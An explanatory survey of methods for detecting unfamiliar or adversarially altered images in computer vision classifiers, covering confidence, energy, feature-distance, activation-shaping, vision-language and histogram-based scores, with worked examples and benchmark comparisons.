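# Detecting unfamiliar or adversarially altered images in computer vision systems

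## What a detector of unusual images has to decide

An image classifier is a program that gives every picture one label from a fixed list, even when no label fits or someone has doctored the picture. Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection develop ways to flag images unlike the training data before anyone acts on the label. The related field of adversarial detection deals with flagging images that an attacker has altered to mislead the classifier.

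A classifier trained on clear daytime photographs of cars, trucks, buses and bicycles might receive three unusual images. The first shows a horse, a class missing from the training data. The second shows a truck in thick fog. The third shows a truck in daylight, but an attacker has changed the image's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, to make the classifier output "bicycle".

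The operator might ask whether an image is unfamiliar, whether somebody altered it, and whether the classifier will label it wrongly. The answers can differ for the same image. For example, a failed attack alters an image without making the label wrong, and a classifier can mislabel a familiar image that nobody altered.

| Image | Unfamiliar? | Altered on purpose? | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
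| Horse | Yes | No | Always, since no correct label exists |
| Truck in fog | In appearance, though not in class | No | Sometimes |
| Altered truck, attack works | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Altered truck, attack fails | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Clear, unaltered truck labelled "bus" | No | No | Yes |

What a detector should flag depends on its purpose. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish new-class detection, which suits people who want to collect examples of new categories and extend the classifier, from failure detection, which suits people who want to catch wrong answers before they do harm. Their example of a single photograph shows that an image can become less familiar to a detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. A standard network correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and three recent detectors ranked it as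 more familiar than 99% of a set of new-class photographs. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence, but the detectors ranked it as more familiar than only 61% to 84% of the new-class set, depending on the detector.

### From pixels to probabilities

Most detectors use numbers that the classifier computes as it labels an image. A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the type used in many experiments in this field, each layer turns its input into a stack of maps called channels. Each channel records how strongly one visual pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of fur, appears at each position in the image. Each number in these maps is a feature, or activation. Near the end, a typical network averages each map over all positions,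 which leaves one number per channel and discards the pattern's location. Detectors that use features usually take them from this stage, just before the classification layer.

The classification layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

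If a photograph produces logits of 5 for truck, 3 for bus, 2 for car and 0 for bicycle, softmax gives truck 84%, bus 11%, car 4% and bicycle under 1%. These probabilities must add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these", so even a photograph of a horse has its probability divided among the four vehicles. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 4 from each gives 1, −1, −2 and −4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, although no class now has much evidence behind it.

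Information lost at one stage of processing cannot be recovered at a later one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a broad criticism of existing detection methods on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network learns features that help it separate its own classes, and its training does not select for others. When they trained a small network only on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features did barely better than chance.

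A network's output probabilities can also mislead a detector. The network may split its probability almost evenly between "car" and "truck" because a familiar photograph contains both. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Li and colleagues found that pictures for which human annotators accepted several labels produced markedly more uncertain outputs than other pictures. Conversely, an unfamiliar image can get a confident label if it falls well inside the region the network assigns to one class.

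### Kinds of shift and kinds of alteration

In *semantic shift*, the class is new, like the horse. In *covariate shift*, the class is on the list but its appearance has changed, through fog, noise, a new camera, or a drawing in place of a photograph. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(x), how often each image x turns up, that leaves P(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image, unchanged. In semantic shift, by their definition, the training and test sets share no labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. This definition is hard to reconcile with photographs, since adding horses to a stream of them changes the mix of images as well as the mix of labels.

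The boundary also depends on what the classifier has learned. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class according to the list of labels, but under that learned distinction it is another animal that looks a little different.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that supports 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) would not count the foggy truck as unfamiliar, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. They found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work, so they propose one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if some region of image-and-label pairs holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Taken literally, this definition would also cover foggy images if no training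 photograph had fog, so in practice the decision depends on the label.

Labels can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues point to an older test set with the class "basin", which is not one of the standard ImageNet classes, though "lakeside" is. Many photographs in the two classes look the same, so no detector can tell them apart from the pixels. From here on, "unfamiliar" covers either kind of shift unless one is specified.

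Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD images do not, but benchmarks define the two differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style or domain. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets in their small-image benchmark by image content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so there they call a test set "near" if existing detectors do badly on it. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how they define it.

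An *adversarial image* is one that somebody altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. It can show a familiar class of object in good weather. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe the basic method as adding small perturbations that lower the softmax score of the true label and so force a wrong prediction. The attacker can use the network itself to compute which way to change each pixel. An *adversarial patch* is a conspicuous pattern confined to one area of the picture. The attacker can often print it and stick it on an object, without ever touching the image file.

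Several older fields work on nearly the same problem. *Anomaly detection* looks for departures from a notion of what is normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits it by the same two shifts. Sensory anomaly detection looks for changes in appearance, such as a damaged part on a production line, and semantic anomaly detection looks for new classes. Neither requires sorting the normal images into classes. In *open-set recognition*, the system must also label the known classes correctly while rejecting unknown ones, which is the usual task in OOD detection too. These last two fields differ mostly in how they test their methods. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field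 on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's.

### A score and a threshold

Every detector reduces an image to a single score and compares it with a threshold. The direction of the scale varies between papers. In *ImageNet-OOD* a high score means the image is familiar, while in *OpenOOD v1.5* it means the image is unfamiliar. Here, a high score means the image is suspicious, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

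Ten invented scores are enough to show how researchers grade such a detector.

| Images | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.15, 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Five unfamiliar and five familiar images make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.15 outranks two familiar ones, the one at 0.45 outranks four, and the remaining three outrank all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 correct pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%, compared with the 50% that random scores would give on average.

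Unlike AUROC, a working system needs a threshold. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of familiar images. Accepting four of the five familiar images would be only 80%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.60 to accept all five. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar images at 0.15 and 0.45, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR99, the same measure at 99%, is also 40% in this tiny list. In a large test set, it can be higher than FPR95 but not lower, because accepting more of the familiar images can require a higher threshold.

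A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95, because the same change can affect the two measures very differently. For example, if the score of the oddest familiar image rises from 0.60 to 0.95, AUROC falls from 84% to 72%, while FPR95 rises from 40% to 100%. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. Detectors that used the logits or the softmax output had an average FPR95 above 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar. Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar images are in use, which affects what share of the alarms are false, or for an attacker who knows the detector and tunes the image to keep its score low.

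Papers differ in which images they call "positive", which can mislead anyone comparing them. Liang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) call the familiar image positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as familiar. This usage is more common in OOD papers, but Zhang and colleagues call the unfamiliar image positive. Papers on adversarial detection usually call the attack positive, so a false positive there is a harmless image flagged as an attack.

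AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, because it compares the same pairs of images, but FPR95 can change. If the unfamiliar images in the toy list are the positives, the detector has to flag all five to catch at least 95% of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.15. It then also flags the familiar images at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, so the "FPR95" is 60% instead of 40%. From here on, FPR95 and FPR99 treat familiar images as the positives, and both measure the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted. Elsewhere, plain terms are safer. A *false alarm* is a flag on a familiar or unaltered image, and a *miss* is an unfamiliar or altered image that passes.

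### The usual test sets

Researchers often use the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and usually serves as familiar data. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, and is the usual familiar set for large experiments. Textures provides unfamiliar data in the form of 5,640 pictures of surface patterns in 47 classes, such as "striped". iNaturalist provides unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals; Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list 675,170 of them in 5,089 classes. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 photographs in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues picked them by hand from the larger collection behind ImageNet, so that they would differ from the standard version's photographs in class but not in style.

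Yang and colleagues removed every organism from the candidates for ImageNet-OOD because categories of living things overlap ("herbivore", for example, contains cattle, an ImageNet class). The dataset is therefore a clean test of whether a detector recognizes new objects, but it doesn't test new animals.

These sets make it possible to measure the difference between the operator's questions. Zhang and colleagues added images of known classes with corruptions, changes in style and similar differences to the familiar side of their ImageNet test. Most detectors then lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD images, because their scores depended on appearance as well as class.

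Yang and colleagues compared two of the simplest scores, the highest softmax probability and the highest logit, averaging over 13 networks with ImageNet as familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as unfamiliar. The logit was slightly better at detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%, but worse at detecting when the classifier's label was wrong, with 84.1% against 86.9%. They found that the two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The logit's small lead came from rating familiar photographs that the classifier had mislabelled as less suspicious, and these are the most important ones for a safety monitor to catch.

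## Scores from a classifier's confidence, its features and class names

The easiest detector to build reuses a number that every classifier computes anyway, the probability of its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this *maximum softmax probability* as a baseline for later researchers to beat. With the sign turned so that a high score is suspicious, it is

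score(x) = 1 − max_k p(class k)

The truck photograph in the previous section has logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Its top probability is 84%, so its score is 0.16.

The 84% is not the chance that the label is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its confidence in its top digit averaged 91%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 80% confidence on the photographs it misclassified. This happens partly because the exponential in the softmax formula turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. In a ten-class network, a lead of 5 over every other logit gives 94% confidence, whether the top logit is 15 or 5.

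The score can still work, because a detector only needs familiar images to score lower than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95% for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of scenery, and 85% for separating handwritten digits from printed characters.

### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by scoring an image with its *energy*:

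E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

High energy suggests that an image is unfamiliar. The truck photograph has an energy of −5.18. Subtracting 4 from every logit would raise the energy to −1.18 but leave the probabilities unchanged, so two images can have the same confidence and different energies. Liu and colleagues give a real pair with nearly equal confidence. A CIFAR-10 network labelled a CIFAR-10 photograph with a confidence of 1.00 and a picture of a house number with 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

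The two scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal.

Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an image is. They argue that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, so on familiar images one logit grows large and lowers the energy. But the training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 4 to every logit changes the energy by 4 but not the loss, so the loss alone doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the same insensitivity inside the network, where moving along one direction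 in feature space raises every logit equally and leaves the softmax output unchanged. The theoretical case for energy is therefore weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest.

A smaller problem is that a trained network may give some classes larger logits than others whatever the image shows, so raw energy combines this bias with the evidence in the image. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for the bias by subtracting each class's average logit over familiar images before computing the energy.

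The empirical case for energy is better, though uneven. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and six unfamiliar test sets, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing the softmax score with energy. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. Liang and colleagues had earlier achieved a similar improvement in FPR95 by softening the softmax probabilities and slightly altering each image to make its predicted class more probable before scoring it. Unlike their method, energy has no settings to tune.

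### Distance from the training images

A feature vector holds more information than the logits. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits for ImageNet. Distance scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, without using the logits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a deviation against the spread that is normal in that direction. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For an image with feature vector f(x), the score is the squared distance to the closest class:

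score(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a network had only two features, which vary independently within a class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the average truck by 2 in only the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. An image that differs by 2 in only the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Both images are the same ordinary distance from the average truck, but the second scores higher because trucks often differ that much in the first feature and hardly ever in the second.

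Lee and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance. The correct class probabilities then have exactly the softmax form, but they need the converse, and a softmax classifier does not necessarily have Gaussian features. They say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a standard statistical test and rejected the assumption for every class. Fitting the features better would not necessarily help, since Li and colleagues found that detection of new classes improved as they replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike.

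Much of Lee and colleagues' success came from two additions to the plain distance. They slightly change each image's pixels to bring it closer to its nearest class, and they combine distances from several layers of the network, using validation images to weight the layers. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and house numbers as unfamiliar data, the FPR95 was 68% for softmax, 45% for the plain distance and 4% with both additions. House numbers are easy to detect this way because they differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in simple visual properties that early layers pick up.

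Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and compare each image with the training images directly. They first divide each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. The score is the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images:

score(x) = distance between z(x) and the k-th closest stored vector, where z(x) = f(x) / length of f(x)

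For example, suppose three stored training images have vectors (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new image with features (3, 4, 0) is divided by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its distances to the stored images are 0.89, 0.28 and 0.63, so with k = 2 its score is 0.63, the second-smallest distance. An image with features (0, 0, 5) becomes (0, 0, 1), which is 1.41 away from all three because it activates a channel that is zero in all of them. Choosing k above 1 prevents a single odd training image from making a strange new one look normal. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

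Their comparison on one CIFAR-10 network shows how much the four scores differ. The numbers are FPR95 in percent. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

| Score | House numbers | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
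| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance have almost the same average performance, but their results differ on nearly every test set. Nearest-neighbour distance has the best average of the four scores, although it is not the best on any single set. It does not fail badly on any of them, which makes it very useful to an operator who doesn't know what kinds of images to expect.

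Distance scores also depend heavily on how the network was trained. Sun and colleagues retrained their network with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. This cut the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 29% to 11%, while Mahalanobis distance on the retrained network had an FPR95 of 17%. But because this method requires retraining, an operator can't simply add the detector to a finished network.

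### Activation shaping

A third group of methods edits the features before computing a score, usually energy. ReAct caps every activation at a ceiling taken from familiar images, on the theory that unfamiliar images often trigger abnormally high activations. ASH deletes the smaller activations of each image and, in one version, scales up those that remain. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) keeps only the order of the activations. The method sorts the activations of each familiar image and averages the sorted lists into one reference profile. It then replaces a new image's largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. With a profile of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the activations (0.2, 3.0, 1.1) become (0.5, 2.0, 1.0). The classification layer turns the edited features into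 logits, and the energy of those logits is the score.

Once the edit has made every image's activations look normal, the energy depends only on which channels are strong. Guglielmo and Masana found that the edit worked mainly by narrowing the spread of scores within both the familiar and unfamiliar groups, which reduced their overlap. Lowering only the activations above the profile helped in most cases, and so did raising only those below it. This counts against ReAct's explanation that abnormally high activations are the problem.

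Guglielmo and Masana tested eight combinations of dataset and network. Their method, which has no settings to tune, had the lowest FPR95 in seven and the highest AUROC in five, even though they gave the competing methods their best settings. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, its FPR95 was 41%, compared with 34% for SCALE, a variant of ASH. ASH and SCALE compute their scaling factor from a ratio of sums of activations, which makes sense only if no activation is negative, but many newer networks have negative activations. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, the scaling version of ASH accepted 99.7% of unfamiliar images.

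Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, report 54% for the same method on a ConvNeXt-B. The two teams used different test sets, and Guglielmo and Masana included near-OOD images, but that alone hardly explains such a gap. The results for plain energy, which has no scaling factor, differ almost as much, at 93% in one paper and 50% in the other. The trained networks may differ, since the same architecture can be trained with different recipes.

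Hassan and colleagues' results show the same instability within a single paper. Energy had a lower average FPR95 than softmax on ConvNeXt-B (50% against 78%), but a higher one on Swin-B, a transformer (78% against 61%). An operator therefore cannot assume that the best score in a published table will also be the best on another network.

DAVIS changes the features rather than the score. Most detectors use each channel's map only after the network has averaged it, and the average can be the same for a faint pattern across the whole image and a strong one in a single corner. DAVIS adds a multiple of the map's standard deviation to the average, or in another version uses the map's maximum instead. The first version lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on Swin-B from 69% to 37%.

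### Comparing an image with class names

A *vision-language model* takes its classes from text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained its image network and text network on images and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. A user can build a vehicle classifier without any training photographs by writing phrases such as "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a bus". The model then picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's.

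*Maximum concept matching* (MCM) applies the softmax idea to these similarities. If s_k is the similarity between the image and the k-th class name, and τ is a small constant that controls how sharply the score reacts to differences, then

score(x) = 1 − max_k exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

*NegLabel* adds a long list of names for things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of the total that goes to these outside names:

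score(x) = sum of exp(s/τ) over outside names / sum of exp(s/τ) over all names

Some invented similarities show the difference. "Horse" and "teapot" are the outside names here, and τ is 0.01.

| Photograph | truck | bus | car | bicycle | horse | teapot | MCM score | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.47 | above 0.99 |

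MCM can flag the horse only if it fits none of the four vehicle names much better than the rest. Like ordinary softmax, MCM can score an image as familiar when it fits all the names badly but one of them a little less badly. NegLabel adds other labels, which the horse can match better than it matches any of the vehicle names.

The example is easier than usual because the list includes the word "horse". In practice, NegLabel draws its outside names from a large vocabulary and keeps those least similar to the known class names. This prevents it from flagging a truck because "lorry" was on the outside list, but it also tends to leave out "tram" and "van", the names that would help most with near-OOD images.

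Web-scale pretraining changes what "unfamiliar" means. For a network trained only on vehicles, a horse is absent from both the training data and the list of classes. CLIP's training data almost certainly included thousands of images of horses, so a horse is unfamiliar only because the user left it off the list. MCM and NegLabel therefore test whether an image belongs to the user's categories, which is often what the user wants. They are much less informative about how the model will handle something that is rare or missing on the web, such as an image from a new kind of medical scanner. For such an image, both the known names and the outside names may be unreliable guides.

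### The case against classifier scores

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix the detectors that depend on a classifier trained only on the known classes. Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to give. An image from a new class can have features close to those of the training images and still be confidently given a known label, so both kinds of score can miss it.

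The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To measure how often this happens at scale, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two *vision transformers* (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). For each network and each unfamiliar set, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples of both. They call this classifier an *oracle* because real detectors don't see the unfamiliar images in advance. They tested it on images it had not trained on and treated its remaining error, which comes from *indistinguishable features*, as the minimum error for any feature-based method.

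A second comparison measures the error caused by *irrelevant features*, which vary for reasons unrelated to whether an image is familiar and obscure the useful ones. Li and colleagues again used the familiar and unfamiliar images together, this time to find the main directions of variation in the features. They computed the Mahalanobis distance on the strongest 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. In an invented example, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 70%, the version with selected directions 82%, and the oracle 90%. Of the 30 points missing from a perfect score, 10 come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant ones and 8 from other causes.

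In the real experiments, selecting directions improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. So these networks often compute something that separates the new images from the old, but the detector cannot identify the directions that contain it. An operator also can't find the right directions once and reuse them for other kinds of new images. On one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that helped most against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals.

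The limit that Li and colleagues describe is less firm than they present it, because their oracle is linear and uses only the pooled features just before the classification layer. A detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better, and so could one that uses earlier layers or the unpooled maps, as DAVIS does. The irrelevant features are also more useful than the experiment suggests, at least for images very different from the training data. Zöngür and colleagues used the weights of the classification layer to split the feature space into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that the classifier nearly ignores. In ResNet-50, at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions have no effect on the logits. Training leaves these directions largely unchanged, so they keep some of the general-purpose character of a randomly initialized network. Zöngür and colleagues found that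 the ignored directions separated far-OOD images from familiar ones better than the full features did. For near-OOD images, they had more success keeping only the directions that the classifier uses. They chose where to split using familiar data alone, which was not possible with Li and colleagues' method of selecting directions.

Logit-based scores can also fail, either because a network is uncertain about familiar images or because it is confident about unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues used only familiar photographs with several plausible labels, which tend to make networks uncertain, the AUROC of logit-based scores on ImageNet-OOD fell to about 0.6. On the "striped" class of the Textures collection, networks labelled many surfaces so confidently that the scores did no better than chance. Across the 14 networks Li and colleagues tested, softmax had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and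 the other logit-based scores were not much better.

Combining the two scores helps only sometimes. Li and colleagues added a normalized softmax score to a normalized Mahalanobis score, and for some networks the sum did better on textures than either score alone. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. When an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, its logits are also the same, so no combination of the scores can separate the two images.

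Another common proposal is to train several networks, or to estimate a range of plausible weights for one, and to flag images on which the resulting predictions disagree. This disagreement measures uncertainty about the model itself, which shrinks as training data accumulates. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, all the plausible models would agree on every image, and the detector would flag nothing as unfamiliar. In a small experiment with those three classes, detection did get worse as they added familiar data. However, they estimated the uncertainty only in the last layer, so the experiment does not measure how quickly disagreement between full networks would fade.

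### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

If a classifier never learns what separates dogs from cats because it never sees dogs, an obvious remedy is to show it some. *Outlier exposure* adds a collection of unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to be undecided about them. The training loss becomes

loss = error on familiar images + α × distance from an even split on outliers

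where α sets the weight of the second term. For the four vehicle classes, an even split is 25% for each. Liu and colleagues made an energy version. It penalizes familiar images whose energy rises above one limit and outliers whose energy falls below another. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a large collection of small web images, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. The average FPR95 fell from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for ordinary outlier exposure.

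These are by far the best numbers in their paper, and a proof in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) helps explain them. If the energy version trains perfectly, an image's energy depends only on the probability that the image came from the familiar set rather than the outlier set. The detector is then equivalent to an ordinary two-class classifier that separates the two sets. It should do well on test images that resemble its outliers, but the proof doesn't cover images that resemble neither set.

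Li and colleagues found this limit in practice. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a set of natural photographs. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. They also tried adding an "anything else" class to a network, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

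The more serious drawback is that the classifier itself can become less accurate when familiar classes look different. Li and colleagues tested their outlier-exposed network on images of CIFAR-10 classes that had been corrupted, for example with noise or fog, or that came from another collection. It was more than ten points less accurate than a network with standard training. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of unusual pictures will also give them for a truck in fog.

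Li and colleagues' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs also fell, whereas Liu and colleagues report that theirs stayed about the same. This could be because Liu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned an already trained network and gave the outlier term a weight of 0.1, while Li and colleagues trained with outliers throughout and used a weight of 0.5. The drop in accuracy on familiar images may therefore be avoidable. However, Liu and colleagues' main results do not cover accuracy when those images are foggy or noisy, which matters more for outdoor cameras.

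### Do larger models solve the problem?

Li and colleagues' own data provide the most encouraging evidence against their argument. Across the 54 networks they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally also detected unfamiliar images better, with softmax as the score. The relation was nearly linear for weak and middling networks. In their table of 14 networks, softmax wrongly accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD photographs with ResNet-50 but 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on web-scale data without human labels. A network that has to learn many distinctions during pretraining is more likely to learn the one a detector later needs.

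Above about 75% accuracy, the linear trend no longer holds, and the choice of pretraining data matters more. Some of the best networks had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which Yang and colleagues picked the photographs for ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC of these networks jumped, although their ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Their pretraining data had already included labelled images of the supposedly new classes. This is evidence that broad pretraining helps with the classes it includes, but it cannot show how the network would handle a class missing from the pretraining data.

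Increasing model size alone did not remove the error floor either. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% with DINOv2 features, and the floor fell very slowly as models grew. The best practical detector also still performed much worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues read this as proof that scaling cannot fix a wrong objective. The trend is still good news for operators, since a better detector is useful even if it never becomes perfect. But a system that accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold is far from reliable.

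### Flagging likely errors instead

Another reply is to stop trying to detect unfamiliarity and instead flag the images that the classifier will probably get wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate task from the start. The top softmax probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. Li and colleagues' main objection to softmax is that it measures doubt about the label, but that is what an error detector should measure. For example, it should flag a familiar photograph that shows both a car and a truck, even though an unfamiliarity detector should let it pass. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that softmax was better than the maximum logit at catching wrong labels.

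It also gives a sensible answer for changes in appearance. Li and colleagues themselves say that for noisy images, or scans from a different hospital, users may prefer a model that handles them to one that flags them. Developers work hard to make a network's output the same for a clear truck and a foggy one, and a detector that uses that output to detect fog works against this goal.

A good classifier makes few errors, which makes them hard to pick out even when the score has a high AUROC. The CIFAR-10 network in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test got about 5% of photographs wrong. Averaged over thresholds, roughly 43% of the photographs that the score flagged were real errors, compared with 5% for random flagging. Most of the alarms were therefore still false.

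Flagging likely errors does not catch confident mistakes about new classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network classified many of the dogs as trucks, with confidences that completely overlapped those for real trucks. A detector that uses only confidence would not flag these dogs as unfamiliar or as likely errors.

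## Histograms of a network's features

A network can label an unfamiliar image confidently even though the activations behind the label are unusual. One way to look for unusual activations that takes little computation is a histogram, which divides the range of possible values into bins and counts how many values fall into each. Among recent detectors, HAct builds a histogram for each image from all the values that the image produces in a layer, while AdaptKAN builds one for each feature from its values across all the training images.

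### HAct: one histogram per image

A layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum, y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + …, where the x_j are the layer's inputs and the W_ij are its weights. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, take the separate products before the layer adds them up, and ignore their signs:

A_ij = |W_ij x_j|

The histogram then gives the share of products in each bin:

h_k = (number of products between α_k and α_(k+1)) / n

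Here the α's are the bin edges and n is the number of products. HAct does not count products below the lowest edge, α_0. Many features are exactly zero, because networks usually replace negative activations with zero, and without this cut-off the zeros would dominate the first bin.

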